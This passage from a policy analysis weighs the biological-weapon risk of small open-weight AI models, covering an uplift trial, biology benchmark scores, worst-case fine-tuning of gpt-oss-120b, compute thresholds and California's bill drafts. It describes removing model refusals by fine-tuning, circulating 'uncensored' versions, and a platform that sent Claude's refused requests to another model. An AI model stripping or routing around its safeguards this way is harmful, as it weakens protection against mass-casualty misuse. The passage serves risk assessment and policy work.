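With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

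The partial results somewhat favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller stages, and the model group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

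### What the interval permits

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimate that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval has the same upper end as the one for the main outcome, but it applies to a single task, not the whole sequence.

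For a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 means that about 28% would complete it with a model. The interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so a model could slightly hinder people, make no difference or more than double their success rate. The researchers think the data probably rule out a larger benefit for an average task. They had not planned this analysis when they registered the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

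Modest gains could compound if a model helped at every step. In Olvera's example of seven steps, a 1.42-fold gain at each one would raise the overall chance of success from about 0.8% to 9%. The trial shows little sign of compounding on that scale. If gains of 1.42 multiplied across the three core tasks, the ratio would be about 2.9, but the researchers' modelled estimate for the three together is 1.32. Its interval, from 0.69 to 2.35, is too wide to settle whether the gains compound.

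Why people failed matters for predicting what better models will do. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the senior researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models can presumably fix these errors. In growing cells, manual skill seemed a smaller obstacle than expected, since more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups still rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests people learn laboratory work better by watching it than by reading about it.

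The work in the trial was also easier than it would be for a person acting alone, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials and simplified some tasks.

### Smaller models and later ones

If the strongest models of mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help, weaker ones should give them less. This inference is reasonable for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the sceptics' case is strongest for models of this size. Such a model stores fewer facts, and wrong facts caused much of the trouble in the DNA task.

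The inference does not cover every model below the threshold. GPT-5 became available to the trial's participants on day 28, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained with less compute than the EU threshold, roughly matched it on Epoch AI's general index. The trial suggests that an open model of that ability would give about the same modest uplift it measured, with the same uncertainty. It sets no upper limit on the uplift from the stronger open models that followed.

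Users of an open model can also train it further on biology, which the trial's participants could not do, and can work with it for longer than the participants' eight weeks. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that outside developers can take months to build the tools that make a new model more useful. Worst-case fine-tuning would show part of what a modified model could do, but Hong and colleagues tested the models largely as their developers supplied them.

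### Novices on biology tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who worked mainly at SecureBio and at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had a technical background, could program, and worked on longer problems, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

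Access to models raised the participants' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too, because accuracy rose about three and a half times. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without them, while experts with internet access but no models scored 31%. The novices with models also beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions.

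The sceptics can point to an exception, a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The group with models did no better than the group without (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' main advantage would have been finding the paper. If so, models add little once people have the right source. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

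Together, the two studies suggest that models of that period helped novices much more with answering written questions than with laboratory work. But the written tests measured only whether an answer was right, and the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep practising with it for years.

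### Misuse that monitoring brought to light

Novices are only part of the concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer had added a function that sent another company's model the requests Claude would refuse.

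In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to its weakest class of models, which gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. In a third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved research on venoms and toxins that could lead to either painkillers or poisons.

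Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm or that the cases show an imminent threat. A sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because it withholds the names of people and institutions. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it gains if customers value monitoring.

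The cases give the sceptics some support, since the users were trained scientists and much of the help was with paperwork. They also weaken the sceptics' argument from the trial, which tested only novices. Scientists who already have a laboratory and the skills to use it do not face the obstacles that stopped most of the participants. Faster planning and analysis might matter more to them, although nobody has measured this in a comparable trial. The bird flu researcher found even weak models useful enough to send them thousands of messages.

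Anthropic could investigate only because the requests passed through its servers. When people run an open model on their own computers, their requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the lack of known biological misuse of open models is weak evidence that none has taken place.

Anthropic also says that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the training text contained little biology. It gives no figures. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept much less of its ability in science than in mathematics, so the effect may be limited in the smallest models.

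### Low risk now and the power to respond later

The evidence so far makes it reasonable to think that small open models add little biological risk today. People who hold this view often conclude that the law needs no way to respond if the risk rises, but that conclusion also requires confidence that the risk will stay low, or that governments could notice a change and act in time.

Forecasters who accept the trial's result still expect models to become more useful. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute: 30 with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before they knew the result, their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. After learning the result, 65 of them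 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But if a new trial found a fivefold uplift, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They define such an outbreak as causing at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage, so an extra half a percentage point of risk would mean at least 500 expected deaths or 5 billion dollars in expected damage. These figures are rough judgements about models in general, and they cover accidents as well as attacks. But they do show that people reassured by one trial would change their minds after another.

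Righetti agrees that the trial suggests the risk is lower than most experts had thought. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. He says this works only if a release is "to a meaningful degree, 'reversible'". An open-weight release cannot meet that condition.

A team of four took more than a year to prepare and run the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5, an open model with general ability similar to GPT-5's, in January. If the trial had found a large uplift from GPT-5, a comparable open model would already have been public, and governments would have needed still longer to respond. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after its signing.

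Sceptics can fairly object that a standing power to restrict models can do harm even if nobody uses it, because a developer who cannot predict whether a release will be lawful may not publish it, or may move abroad. A full trial for every small model would also be far too expensive. Active Site's trial cost 1.9 million dollars, more than the estimated cost of the compute needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters. These are reasons to keep any such power narrow and to share the cost of testing. Righetti notes that once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model to a trial is straightforward.

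The open letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For a disease that spreads between people, that could mean waiting for an epidemic. A large uplift in a controlled trial would be an earlier warning, and it would meet the sceptics' own standard of added risk.

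## What open models below the thresholds have scored in biology

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence on what open models can do in biology comes from written tests. At least one open-weight model trained with less compute than the thresholds already matches trained biologists on these tests, which bears directly on the dispute between the three views. How much this result matters depends on how the tests work.

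### What the tests measure

The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions that combine text and images, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Each describes a virology experiment, often with a picture, that the person or model answering has to troubleshoot. Some questions need only theory, while others need practical know-how that laboratory workers pick up from experience and rarely write down. Experts average about 22%, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open-weight model for writing software.

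The experts' average looks low partly because of the scoring. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a model has to select every correct statement and no wrong ones. A question with five statements has 31 possible answers, not counting the empty one, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary four-option question. On Meta's private test of laboratory knowledge, which uses both formats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on questions with one right answer and 42.2% on those with several.

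Evaluators also use different versions of the virology test. Meta used 101 questions without images. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 questions with images, also from SecureBio, on which people averaged 40%. A score of 40% therefore equals the human average on OpenAI's version but is nearly twice the human average on Meta's.

The other tests in the studies below cover related skills:

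| Test | Task | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer practical questions about working with high-priority pathogens | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot molecular biology | 33% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) |
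| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (OpenAI) | Answer obscure practical questions | 80% (the experts' most common answer) |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge with civilian and military uses | – |

A high score shows that a model can solve written problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that such scores may not predict performance in a real laboratory, and that developers can raise them by training for the test. The models in Active Site's laboratory trial were among the best of their time, but did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks. A low score can understate a model's ability, because the model may refuse to answer questions it could answer well.

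### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before the release. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant biological data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

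The team produced a version that no longer refused dangerous requests and trained it further for biology. The training gave it a web browser and used public and private biology questions, along with exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team then compared it with a version of o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, that also did not refuse. The other comparison models were open-weight: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The last two came out during the study, which raised OpenAI's baseline.

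OpenAI's standard was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
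| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long questions on stages of making a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |

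TroubleshootingBench is the most informative comparison with the other open models. OpenAI created it from procedures that PhD scientists had used themselves and that are not online, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Both the fine-tuned model and the original did better on it than the other open models.

On the long questions, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown almost nothing about what an attacker could get from it.

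Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss-120b's improvement to the end of refusals and to the web browser, which suggests that the biology training itself added less. Even after extra practice at finding errors in procedures, the model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either, so an attacker may gain little by using more compute to answer biology questions. These results are evidence against the idea that a small amount of further training can turn any open model into a biology expert. But gpt-oss-120b had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and a model that had received less might improve more.

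OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss-120b's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. The researchers expected this to lower the model's biology results, but it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. The company also found that one or more existing open models came close to the fine-tuned model on most tests, so releasing it would add little risk. The comparison was not entirely fair, since OpenAI had fine-tuned only its own model. Fine-tuning the others would presumably have raised their scores, making the release look even less significant but open models as a group look more dangerous.

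Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small increases from one release to the next can add up. They warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" may reach High. OpenAI had first treated a closed model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology only weeks before it released gpt-oss.

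No law would have required this study. At that time neither state law existed, and gpt-oss-120b appears to fall well below the EU threshold. OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million H100-hours for its training run. With the Commission's figures for chip speed and utilisation, that comes to:

2.1×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989×10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 3.7×10^24 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the total would be 2.2×10^24, and at 100% it would be 7.5×10^24. Epoch AI's estimate of 4×10^24 to 5×10^24 is consistent with this. The model card lists the hours under pre-training, so they may not include later reinforcement learning. At 50% utilisation, OpenAI would have had to use another 3.5 million H100-hours to reach 10^25.

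The parameter formula suggests a lower total. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so OpenAI would have needed about 120 trillion training tokens to use 3.7×10^24 FLOP, almost four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The chips may have spent more time waiting than the Commission's 50% figure assumes. Both estimates are below the threshold.

The budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker is also relevant to the Commission's one-third rule for modified models. One third of the original compute is 700,000 H100-hours, or about 1.4 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. A company that spent slightly more would become the provider of its modified version, though with only the ordinary duties.

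### Four open models on the same questions

Meta tested its Code World Model (CWM) alongside three larger open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. CWM has 32 billion parameters and was built for programming, so its biology scores are a useful guide to how much biology a medium-sized model learns incidentally. The virology scores cover only the 101 questions without images.

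| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 40.7% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 48.1% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 47.4% | 33% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding mistakes in procedures) | 17.7% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 25.0% | – |
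| WMDP-Bio | 78.1% | 83.2% | 86.4% | 86.3% | – |

On the virology test, gpt-oss-120b scored clearly above the experts' average of 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 49%. The intervals for the other three models include 22%, so they are roughly level with the experts.

The models score much alike on the older WMDP-Bio. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b have practically the same score on it but are 13 points apart in virology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risks. A model's average over many tests can therefore hide the gains that matter most.

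Meta concluded that releasing CWM would not add meaningfully to the risk from models already available. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this marginal comparison alone. Meta also did no worst-case fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This seems too optimistic, since an attacker without such skills can download a version that someone else has modified. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Meta says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

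The assessment also included LitQA, a test in which each question depends on information from a particular scientific paper. All four models did much better when they could search a collection of those papers, and CWM then performed about as well as the much larger Qwen3-Coder. A search tool can evidently make up for some of a smaller model's missing knowledge. Searching was easy, though, because the collection contained no other papers.

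### Tests by RAND and SaferAI

The strongest open models of 2026 came out well after gpt-oss. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that her team had recently evaluated several open-weight models. The team found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and their safeguards cheap to remove. She did not name the models in the interview, so the result cannot be matched to a compute estimate.

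Like the sceptics, Guerra described getting information from a model as only one small step towards an attack. She also said that testing the risk from start to finish is very hard, so evaluators rely on separate snapshots. In August 2026 she told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

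SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports, citing TechCrunch, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or the biology tasks with both civilian and military uses.

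The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and reached a less dramatic conclusion about its general ability. CAISI (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and put it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. This is compatible with SaferAI's result, but the two evaluations measured different things and compared GLM-5.2 with different models. SaferAI's is more relevant here because it includes biology.

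Refusals make comparisons with closed models harder. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete its cybersecurity test of the model. If closed models refuse biology questions too, their scores will understate their ability, and open models will seem closer to them than they are.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of risk for open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average. This may deter casual misuse, but a determined user can remove the behaviour. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study of model-generated protein sequences in which refusals poorly predicted how risky the sequences were.

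### Compute and scores together

Beam is also an example of how difficult it has become to say whether a large open model is below the EU threshold. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time, and Reflection AI pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The company then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, which the Commission's broader "cumulative" count would presumably include. If those chips were only as fast as an H100, the total would be:

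10,500 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds × (989×10^12) × utilisation ≈ 2.5×10^25 FLOP × utilisation

Beam would then cross 10^25 if utilisation averaged about 27%. The GB300 is a newer and faster chip, so lower utilisation would be enough. However, most of the machines in this run were generating text, and chips usually do that at far below their peak speed.

Counting operations gives a lower estimate. The run produced just over 100 million attempts at tasks. If an attempt averaged 100,000 tokens, generating them and training on them (eight operations per active parameter) would have taken about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, bringing Beam's total to about 5.2×10^24. Beam would reach the 10^25 threshold only if attempts averaged about 360,000 tokens. It is therefore probably below the threshold, but close enough that its developer could not ignore the question.

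Given their active parameter counts, CWM, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick would need about 52, 48 and 98 trillion training tokens respectively to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, so all three are probably below the EU threshold, and far below the state thresholds.

The table lists open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. A dash means the table gives no figure, though someone may have tested the model or estimated its compute. "Virology" refers to the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the GPQA score covers physics and chemistry as well as biology.

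| Model | Parameters (active) | Training compute and basis | Biology result | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student | 7 billion (all) | 8.2×10^23, Epoch AI | – (GPQA 49.1%) | No | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | About 4×10^23, chip-hours | – (GPQA 71.5%) | No | No |
| CWM | 32 billion (all) | – | Virology 23.8%, Meta | Probably not | No |
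| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion (all) | 7.1×10^24, Epoch AI | – | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 3.7×10^24, chip-hours | Virology 40.7%, Meta; similar to o3 after fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 2.5×10^24, parameters and tokens | – | No | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion (–) | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – (17 billion) | – | Virology 27.3%, Meta | Probably not | No |
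| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion (35 billion) | – | Virology 25.7%, Meta | Probably not | No |
| Beam | 501 billion (23.4 billion) | 3.3×10^24 before reinforcement learning, parameters and tokens | – | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | – (37 billion) | About 4×10^24 for the original R1, Epoch AI | 3 to 5 points below fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, with browsing, Wallace and colleagues | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | – | – | Comparable to fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues | – | – |
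| Kimi K2.5 | – | 5.8×10^24, Epoch AI | – | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 9.7×10^24, parameters and tokens | – | Too close to call | No |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, SaferAI | – | – |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, has 320 billion parameters. If a tenth of them are active at a time, Z.ai would need to pre-train the model on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

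### Models under about 30 billion parameters

There is the least evidence on biology for the models that are easiest to use in secret. Of the models with scores on SecureBio's tests, CWM comes closest to being one of these. It matched the experts' average on all three tests and scored about 15 points below gpt-oss-120b on each. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, its weights would take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. So a model that one person can run at home already does about as well as an expert on written laboratory problems, even though its developer trained it for something else.

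OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is smaller still and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did its worst-case fine-tuning only on the larger model, so the smaller one's ability in biology must be estimated from other results. On GPQA it scored 71.5%, the same as DeepSeek-R1, which took about ten times as much compute to train. It did much worse on factual recall. In a test of short factual questions without internet access, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and 91% incorrectly, while gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly.

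These results allow only a very rough guess about virology. If the smaller model kept the same share of the larger one's ability as it does on GPQA, after allowing for guessing, it would score about 34% on Meta's virology questions. If it kept only as much as it does in factual recall, it would score about 16%. The experts scored 22%. A web browser would probably move the model towards the higher figure, since it would need to recall less.

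The small students of DeepSeek-R1, which lost much of their teacher's ability in science, would probably do worse on virology than gpt-oss-20b.

These results therefore support the sceptics' view of today's smallest models. None shows that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters would help a novice more than the strong models in Active Site's trial did, and there is good reason to expect it would help less. But the results offer little reassurance about the next few years. A 32-billion-parameter model has already matched the expert average on written tests, and gpt-oss-20b shows that reasoning ability can move quickly from large models to small ones. All these models are so far below the thresholds that no change in how compute is counted would bring them under the heaviest duties, unless the count included a large teacher model's compute.

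### Large models below the thresholds

The case for concern is much stronger for large models. In August 2025, worst-case fine-tuning brought gpt-oss-120b to about the level of o3 on SecureBio's tests, with less than half the compute of the EU threshold. OpenAI judged that this was still below its High capability level. The laboratory trial is a reasonable guide to that model, since the closed models in it were probably at least as good.

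It is a poorer guide to the open models of 2026. GLM-5.2 matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. On SaferAI's tasks, which included biology, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models. An open model has plausibly reached the level at which OpenAI adds special safeguards to its own products, and safeguards on an open model are cheap to remove. Reaching that level would not show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, because OpenAI did not base ChatGPT agent's classification on anyone succeeding in a laboratory.

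It is less certain whether a model of this kind falls below the EU threshold, because the results for GLM-5.2 do not include a compute estimate. Epoch AI estimated that its predecessor, GLM-4.7, used between 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, but Z.ai may have used much more for GLM-5.2. The best indirect evidence comes from Kimi K2.5, which is below the threshold and roughly matched GPT-5, released by OpenAI a few weeks after ChatGPT agent. A biology score from worst-case fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5 would be more useful for the dispute than almost any other test result, because the model's compute is already known.

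The California and New York thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26, so the strongest open models in biology are probably all outside those laws. Every model in the table with a compute estimate is below 10^26 by a factor of about ten or more, except Beam, whose reinforcement learning could narrow the gap somewhat. GLM-5.2 would be covered only if it used more than 20 times as much compute as GLM-4.7.

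Voluntary testing does not reliably fill the gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, another RAND publication, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners, but the concern was its cybersecurity skills, not biology.

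## Triggers based on what a model can do

Evaluators have measured the biology skills of several open models that fall below every compute threshold, so a law could use such measurements to decide which developers have duties. To write a capability-based trigger, legislators can name a dangerous capability, set a threshold score on a particular test, or cover any model that performs as well as a chosen reference model.

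### Three ways to write the rule

A capability-based rule specifies the help that legislators fear, and evaluators must determine whether a model can give it. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 defined a "dangerous capability" to include expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of that draft, explains that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through the work. Such a definition stays useful over time because the same help remains just as dangerous. But competent evaluators can disagree about what counts as expert-level help, and nobody can run the full test because it would require making a weapon.

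A fixed score threshold leaves much less room for disagreement. Suppose a law covered every model that beat the expert average of 22% on the text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test. It would cover gpt-oss-120b, which scored 40.7%, and Meta's programming model CWM, which scored 23.8%. CWM would have fallen below the threshold if it had answered two fewer of the 101 questions correctly. The law would also have to specify the version of the test, the scoring method and the tools a model may use. The version matters because people average 40% on the one OpenAI used.

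The third form compares a model with a reference model on an agreed list of tests. Legislators then have to decide which existing model worries them, rather than which score is dangerous. They could choose ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, and cover every model that matches it on biology tests. If the reference model is closed, a regulator would need to store its scores, because its owner can change or withdraw it, and there would then be no reference score for new tests. If the reference model has open weights, anyone could repeat the comparison years later.

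The July draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine which developers the law covers, and the committee expected that the options might include capability thresholds. The attorney general would have had to consider whether developers could know early if they were covered, whether the rule was simple, and whether outsiders could verify a developer's status. Compute thresholds do well on all three criteria. The table applies the same criteria to the other options.

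| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the budget | Mostly, apart from disputes over what to count | Partly, from cloud records |
| Named dangerous capability | No | No, it needs expert judgement | Partly, if the weights are public |
| Score on a set test | Only as a forecast | Yes, once someone has run the test | Yes, if they have access to the test |
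| Performance equal to a reference model | Roughly, by comparison with similar models | Only if the law lists the tests | Yes, if the reference model stays available |

### The early drafts of SB 1047

California came close to combining two of these forms in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, used a comparison in early drafts to decide which models the bill covered, and a named capability to decide what their developers had to do.

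The 16 April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model in either of two cases. The first was training with more than 10^26 operations. The second was training with enough compute that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by the benchmarks that developers commonly use for general performance.

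The second condition would have reached smaller training runs as algorithmic efficiency improved. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 with about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. At the sixfold rate, the developer would need about 2.8×10^24 FLOP, and the condition would have covered Kimi K2.5 and perhaps gpt-oss-120b. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the condition was meant to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm as the right threshold changed.

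Much of this depended on the words "in 2024". The Senate Judiciary Committee describes them as left over from an earlier draft and reports that Wiener had agreed to remove them, though they were still in the bill in June. The words fix the reference point, so the condition covers smaller and smaller training runs as methods improve. If they were removed, the comparison would presumably be with whatever a run of 10^26 FLOP can currently produce. That standard would rise as methods improved across the field, so only unusually efficient developers would be covered below the threshold.

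The comparison also had faults as a way of finding dangerous small models. It concerned general performance, so it would have missed a model that was mediocre overall but excellent in biology. It was based on the performance a developer could expect from the amount of compute, and the developer of a distilled model could argue that its performance came from the teacher model instead. Finally, the reference model did not exist. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP, so a developer would have had to guess how the reference model would perform.

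For covered models, the central question was whether they had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause one of several listed harms, and that the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. The first listed harm was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties. The definition is a test of uplift, measured against everything except covered models. A developer could not excuse its model because a rival's covered model gave the same help, but it could point to small open models that the bill did not cover. Better sub-threshold models would therefore have made the large ones look less hazardous.

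The definition also included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. Modification included giving the model tools or data and removing its safeguards. The April draft therefore required worst-case fine-tuning more than a year before OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss.

A developer could avoid most duties through a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. It could do so by comparison if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and had no greater general capability, than either an exempt model or an uncovered model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. This uses the reference-model idea in reverse, to exempt models, and would have been easy for developers well behind the leaders.

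### Why Wiener removed the comparison

The first complaint, which a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made to the Senate Judiciary Committee, was that nobody could say what the definition meant in practice. The committee's analysis was otherwise favourable to the bill, but the committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones. Wiener promised to work on it.

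The second complaint was that the comparison would eventually cover smaller models with similar general ability, as it was intended to. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a policy newsletter from June 2024, reports this fear. Wiener amended the bill that month, saying he wanted to leave "startups free to innovate without any new burdens". The industry coalition had also argued that the bill failed to address small but dangerous models, and the amendment made the bill less likely to cover them.

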